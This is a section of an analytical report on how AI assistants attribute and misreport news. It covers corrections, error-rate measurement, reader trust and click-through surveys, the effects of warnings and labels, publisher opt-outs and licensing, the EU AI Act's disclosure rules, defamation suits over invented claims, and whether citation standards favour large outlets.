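Some of the standards conflict. The toolkit lists paywalled sources and sources in a different language from the answer as faults. But the original report of a Hungarian story is usually in Hungarian, and a newspaper that pays reporters may charge its readers. A system that avoids both faults will tend to cite free English-language rewrites. The best solution is probably to link to both versions and name the outlet that did the reporting.

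Attribution is also harder when news outlets republish agency stories. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF complained that Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" when the articles came almost entirely from agencies such as AFP. Crediting AFP and linking to the copy on RTBF's site would be more accurate.

The toolkit's checklists include no way to correct an answer after a reader has seen it. Suppose the Gazette corrects the saving from the pool's closure to $240,000. The assistant needs to read the corrected page before it answers the next person, and someone should also tell the people who already received the wrong figure. An assistant that stores conversations could add a note to each one that contained the mistake. A newspaper can't reach everyone who bought Tuesday's edition, so AI companies could in principle correct errors better than newspapers can. None of the main assistants seems to offer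 such corrections for news.

Publishing error rates by language would cost the most. Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers in some language contain a serious error. The number of answers that people must check to estimate this within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, is:

> *n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456

For the 14 languages in the EBU study, that comes to about 6,400 answers per assistant. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers across all four assistants, which gives a margin of error of about nine points for a result near 45%. Newsrooms could not regularly check 6,400 answers per assistant by hand, but a large AI company could, particularly if it used models to judge the answers and had people check a sample. Someone outside the company should choose the questions, because a company could lower its error rate by asking easy ones.

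### What AI companies have promised

AI companies mostly promise links. Perplexity has described its product as giving an "accessible, conversational, and verifiable answer," in a statement quoted by Columbia Journalism Review. Google designed AI Overviews to let readers trace claims to particular pages. In December 2023, OpenAI announced a licensing deal with Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico, and promised that ChatGPT's answers would credit the publisher's articles and link to the full text.

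The tests in earlier sections show that AI systems do not always meet these goals. Perplexity did best in the Tow Center's test of news excerpts but got 37% of them wrong.

For corrections, companies mostly offer buttons for reporting a bad answer, and Google has published guidance for website owners whose work an AI Overview misattributes. These measures fall well short of the corrections test, since a button doesn't commit the company to correcting errors by a deadline or telling earlier readers. Companies publish some error rates, such as those from Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, but that benchmark involves no search, so it doesn't measure how often AI Overviews misreport the news in Hindi or Spanish.

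Companies also warn users that answers may be wrong and advise them to check, so their approach relies heavily on them to do so.

### How much readers trust AI answers

Most people who use AI for news trust it. Simon reports that in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, 72% of those who had used AI for news trusted what it told them, as did 75% of those who had asked it factual questions. The survey covered about 2,000 people in each of nine countries in August and September 2026.

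When asked why they use AI, 64% of respondents chose faster and easier answers and 56% liked being able to converse with it. Only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Evidence that chatbots make mistakes may therefore not persuade many people to stop using them.

In the Reuters Institute's larger Digital News Report survey, 20% of the public trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. The 44% is well below Simon's 72%, probably in part because the surveys covered different countries and groups of users. Neither survey shows that using a chatbot makes people trust it, since people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them.

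Trust also depends on which outlet an answer names. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, commissioned an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports that more than 90% of people trusted an answer if they completely trusted its source. That share was about 25% if they had no feelings either way about the source, and about 10% if they completely distrusted it.

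The AOP wants AI companies to pay its members, and this result helps its case. The result is only a correlation, though, and part of it may come from people who trust most things they read. If a familiar name does make an answer more believable, it will also make a false answer more believable. In the EBU study, more than half of Gemini's answers contained false or unverifiable claims about their sources, often naming the broadcaster that readers in that country knew best.

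### How often readers open the links

In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a third of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the source links, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

The 2026 Digital News Report asked a similar question about chatbots in 27 markets. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often clicked through to news sources from AI, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. But only 9% in those markets used chatbots for news, so the 4% represents roughly four in ten of those users.

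In the AOP survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*).

People's browsing records show far fewer clicks. The Pew Research Center analyzed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults. Nearly six in ten of the Google users among them saw an AI Overview that month, according to MediaPost's *Google's AI Overviews Reduce Clicks, Fueling Publisher Concerns*. Pew found that users clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to results pages without a summary.

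These figures aren't directly comparable with the survey results. Pew counted visits of every kind, including searches for a celebrity's age, and someone who "often" checks news sources may not bother for those. Searches that produce Overviews are also more likely to be simple questions, so the summary doesn't explain all of the drop from 15% to 8%. Even so, 1% is so far below what people report that the survey figures are probably much too high. The Reuters Institute itself warns that people may misremember how often they click or give the answer that sounds more responsible.

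Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites also fell 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat cited by the University of Oxford. AI answers may not account for the whole drop, since people's habits and Google's ranking also changed. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that the total number of clicks from search to websites was fairly stable. Both claims could be true if news sites lost visits while other sites gained them.

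Chatbot users who open links are somewhat more skeptical than readers who arrive from elsewhere. In the Digital News Report, the most common reason for opening a link was to get more detail, but chatbot users gave this reason less often (51%) than search users (59%) and were more likely to want to verify the news or learn about its source. In the AOP survey, about a third of people who completely trusted a source saw no need to go further than the AI answer, as did a third of those who completely distrusted it.

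Frequent use may also make people less careful. About a quarter of those who used AI Mode once a month stopped at its answer, compared with almost 40% of daily users.

Links can still protect readers who never open them, if the few who do can get mistakes corrected. If a million people see an AI Overview and 1% open a source, 10,000 people could notice that the source contradicts the summary. At present, though, reporting the error may not change what the other 990,000 see.

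### Whether warnings and labels help

In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral showed a large sample of Americans search results with randomly varied features. Adding reference links raised people's trust in AI answers, even when the links were wrong or invented. Highlighting the model's confidence in its statements lowered trust, even when that confidence was high.

General labels also lead people to rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines are true or false. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) labeled headlines as AI-generated in experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found that this lowered accuracy ratings about a third as much as labeling a headline false. Many participants took the label to mean that AI had written the whole story without human help.

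Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon also found that an AI label made people trust a news article less, but that listing the sources used largely canceled the effect. Taken with Li and Aral's result, this suggests that readers respond more to the presence of a source list than to its contents, which is not very reassuring.

A general warning that AI can make mistakes therefore does little to help readers find them. It may still be worth having, because 37% of people in the AOP survey, and about 45% of those aged 45 to 54, didn't realize that AI tools can make up information or sources. But a specific warning, such as "The linked article does not give this date," would show readers which claim to doubt. The checking programs described earlier could generate such warnings, though they would also flag some true statements. Researchers could compare the two kinds of warning by measuring how many false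 claims readers catch with each and how many true ones they reject.

### Whom readers blame

Readers may blame a news organization for an error that an AI system made. The EBU and BBC cite BBC research in which 42% of British adults said that mistakes in an AI summary would lower their trust in the outlet whose news it summarized. Just over a third said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35.

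The 42% figure reflects how people expect they would react. It doesn't show that a broadcaster has lost trust because of an AI summary, and people who don't notice an error won't blame anyone for it. Researchers could measure the effect on trust by showing people the same faulty summary with and without the BBC's name and comparing their trust in the BBC before and after.

Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* also suggests that people hold several parties responsible. In the survey of 2,000 British adults it describes, 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but people also held media brands directly responsible for how it was used. That question covered the media's own use of AI, not errors such as Apple's false alert under the BBC's name.

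Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's media director, said in the EBU (2025) announcement of the October study that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all." The study examined AI answers and didn't measure whether this happens. The 2026 surveys suggest that too much trust may be the more immediate problem among people who use AI for news.

### What publishers can refuse or negotiate

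Publishers have gained some power to withhold their work. Reeves reports that in June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled that Google must let publishers opt out of AI Overviews. Google began testing its opt-out switch the same month. In draft rules published in January, the CMA had also proposed requiring Google to credit publishers properly in AI answers.

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a competition investigation into whether Google uses publishers' articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in search. In the United States, Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025.

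But opting out doesn't make the answer more accurate, and if the system relies on a rewrite instead, the Gazette also loses the link.

A license gives a publisher more scope to ask for accuracy. The contract could require exact quotations, a direct link and a correction within a day, and let the publisher audit a sample of answers. Publishers keep their contracts private, so outsiders can't tell how many include such terms. Reeves complains that this secrecy also stops publishers from negotiating together, which he calls a strategy of "divide and conquer." A license binds only the companies that sign it, so even a strict one would not help an outlet that no AI company wants to pay.

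### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, and sets disclosure rules for two groups. One is providers, the companies that develop AI systems. They must make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, and they must mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to comply with the marking rule.

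Organizations that use an AI system in their work must disclose when AI produced text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Gazette would therefore need to label AI bullet points only if no editor had checked them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

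It's less clear how the deployer rule applies to a chatbot's private reply, which arguably isn't "published". An AI Overview shown in millions of searches is a harder case. Either way, Article 50 does not require the text to be true, name its source or carry a correction, so a false alert with a clear AI label would comply.

People harmed by a false answer can sue for defamation, with mixed results so far. In 2023, ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. ChatGPT had invented the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and partly because ChatGPT had warned that its answers could be wrong, even though such general warnings do little for readers.

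In September 2025, a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google the same year, alleging that an AI Overview had falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company.

News organizations can also object to the misuse of their names. Dow Jones and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024, mainly for copying their articles, but also alleged that it had violated their trademarks by attributing invented text to them. The New York Times made a related trademark claim in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Such claims are stronger if a publisher can show the false attribution harmed its reputation. The BBC's 42% figure offers some support for such harm, though evidence of an actual loss of trust would be more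 persuasive.

These cases will not help with most of the errors in the EBU study. Nobody can sue over an answer that confused the number of people missing after a flood, and few would sue over a dropped qualifier.

### Whether the standards would entrench large outlets

Rules that favor trusted sources could mainly benefit outlets that are already large. Negotiating permission takes time and lawyers, and an AI company will probably sign with Reuters long before it signs with the Westmouth Gazette. The AOP survey also suggests a commercial reason to prefer large outlets. If people trust an answer far more when they trust its source, a company gains by citing the BBC's version of a story even if the Gazette uncovered it.

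Advanced Television reports that in July 2026 the EBU asked a UN forum on AI to recognize public service media as a "trust anchor" in national AI rules. This would give the EBU's own members special treatment. Many public broadcasters have earned that trust, but the EBU's members also include Hungary's public broadcaster, which press freedom groups accused of carrying government propaganda under Orbán. A rule based on an outlet's legal status would have favored it over independent newsrooms such as Telex.

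IPPR's *Revealed* argues that AI companies should pay fairly for news and follow clear rules that protect a variety of outlets. It also proposes using public money for an AI news service led by the BBC. The service could direct readers to smaller outlets, but it would give Britain's largest news organization more say in which outlets they see.

AI companies can reasonably argue that they shouldn't need permission for every news report they use. Copyright protects a reporter's wording but generally not the facts, so anyone may report that Westmouth is closing its pool. Newspapers rely on this freedom whenever they follow up a rival's story. If an assistant could use only licensed reports, its answers would draw on fewer outlets, and readers would have fewer accounts to compare.

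A completely open system also has problems, because it would treat the Kalamazoo Beacon, which covered a single candidate, like any other local paper. Some judgment about quality is unavoidable, and the toolkit's entry on sources with poor editorial control reflects this.

If AI systems credited the outlet that did the original reporting, famous outlets would have less of an advantage. To identify that outlet, a system could compare publication times and look for phrases such as "the Gazette reported" in later articles. This would sometimes pick the wrong outlet, and the first report of a story may contain mistakes that later ones fix. Researchers could test the approach by collecting stories that small papers broke and larger ones rewrote, then counting how often each assistant links to the small paper.
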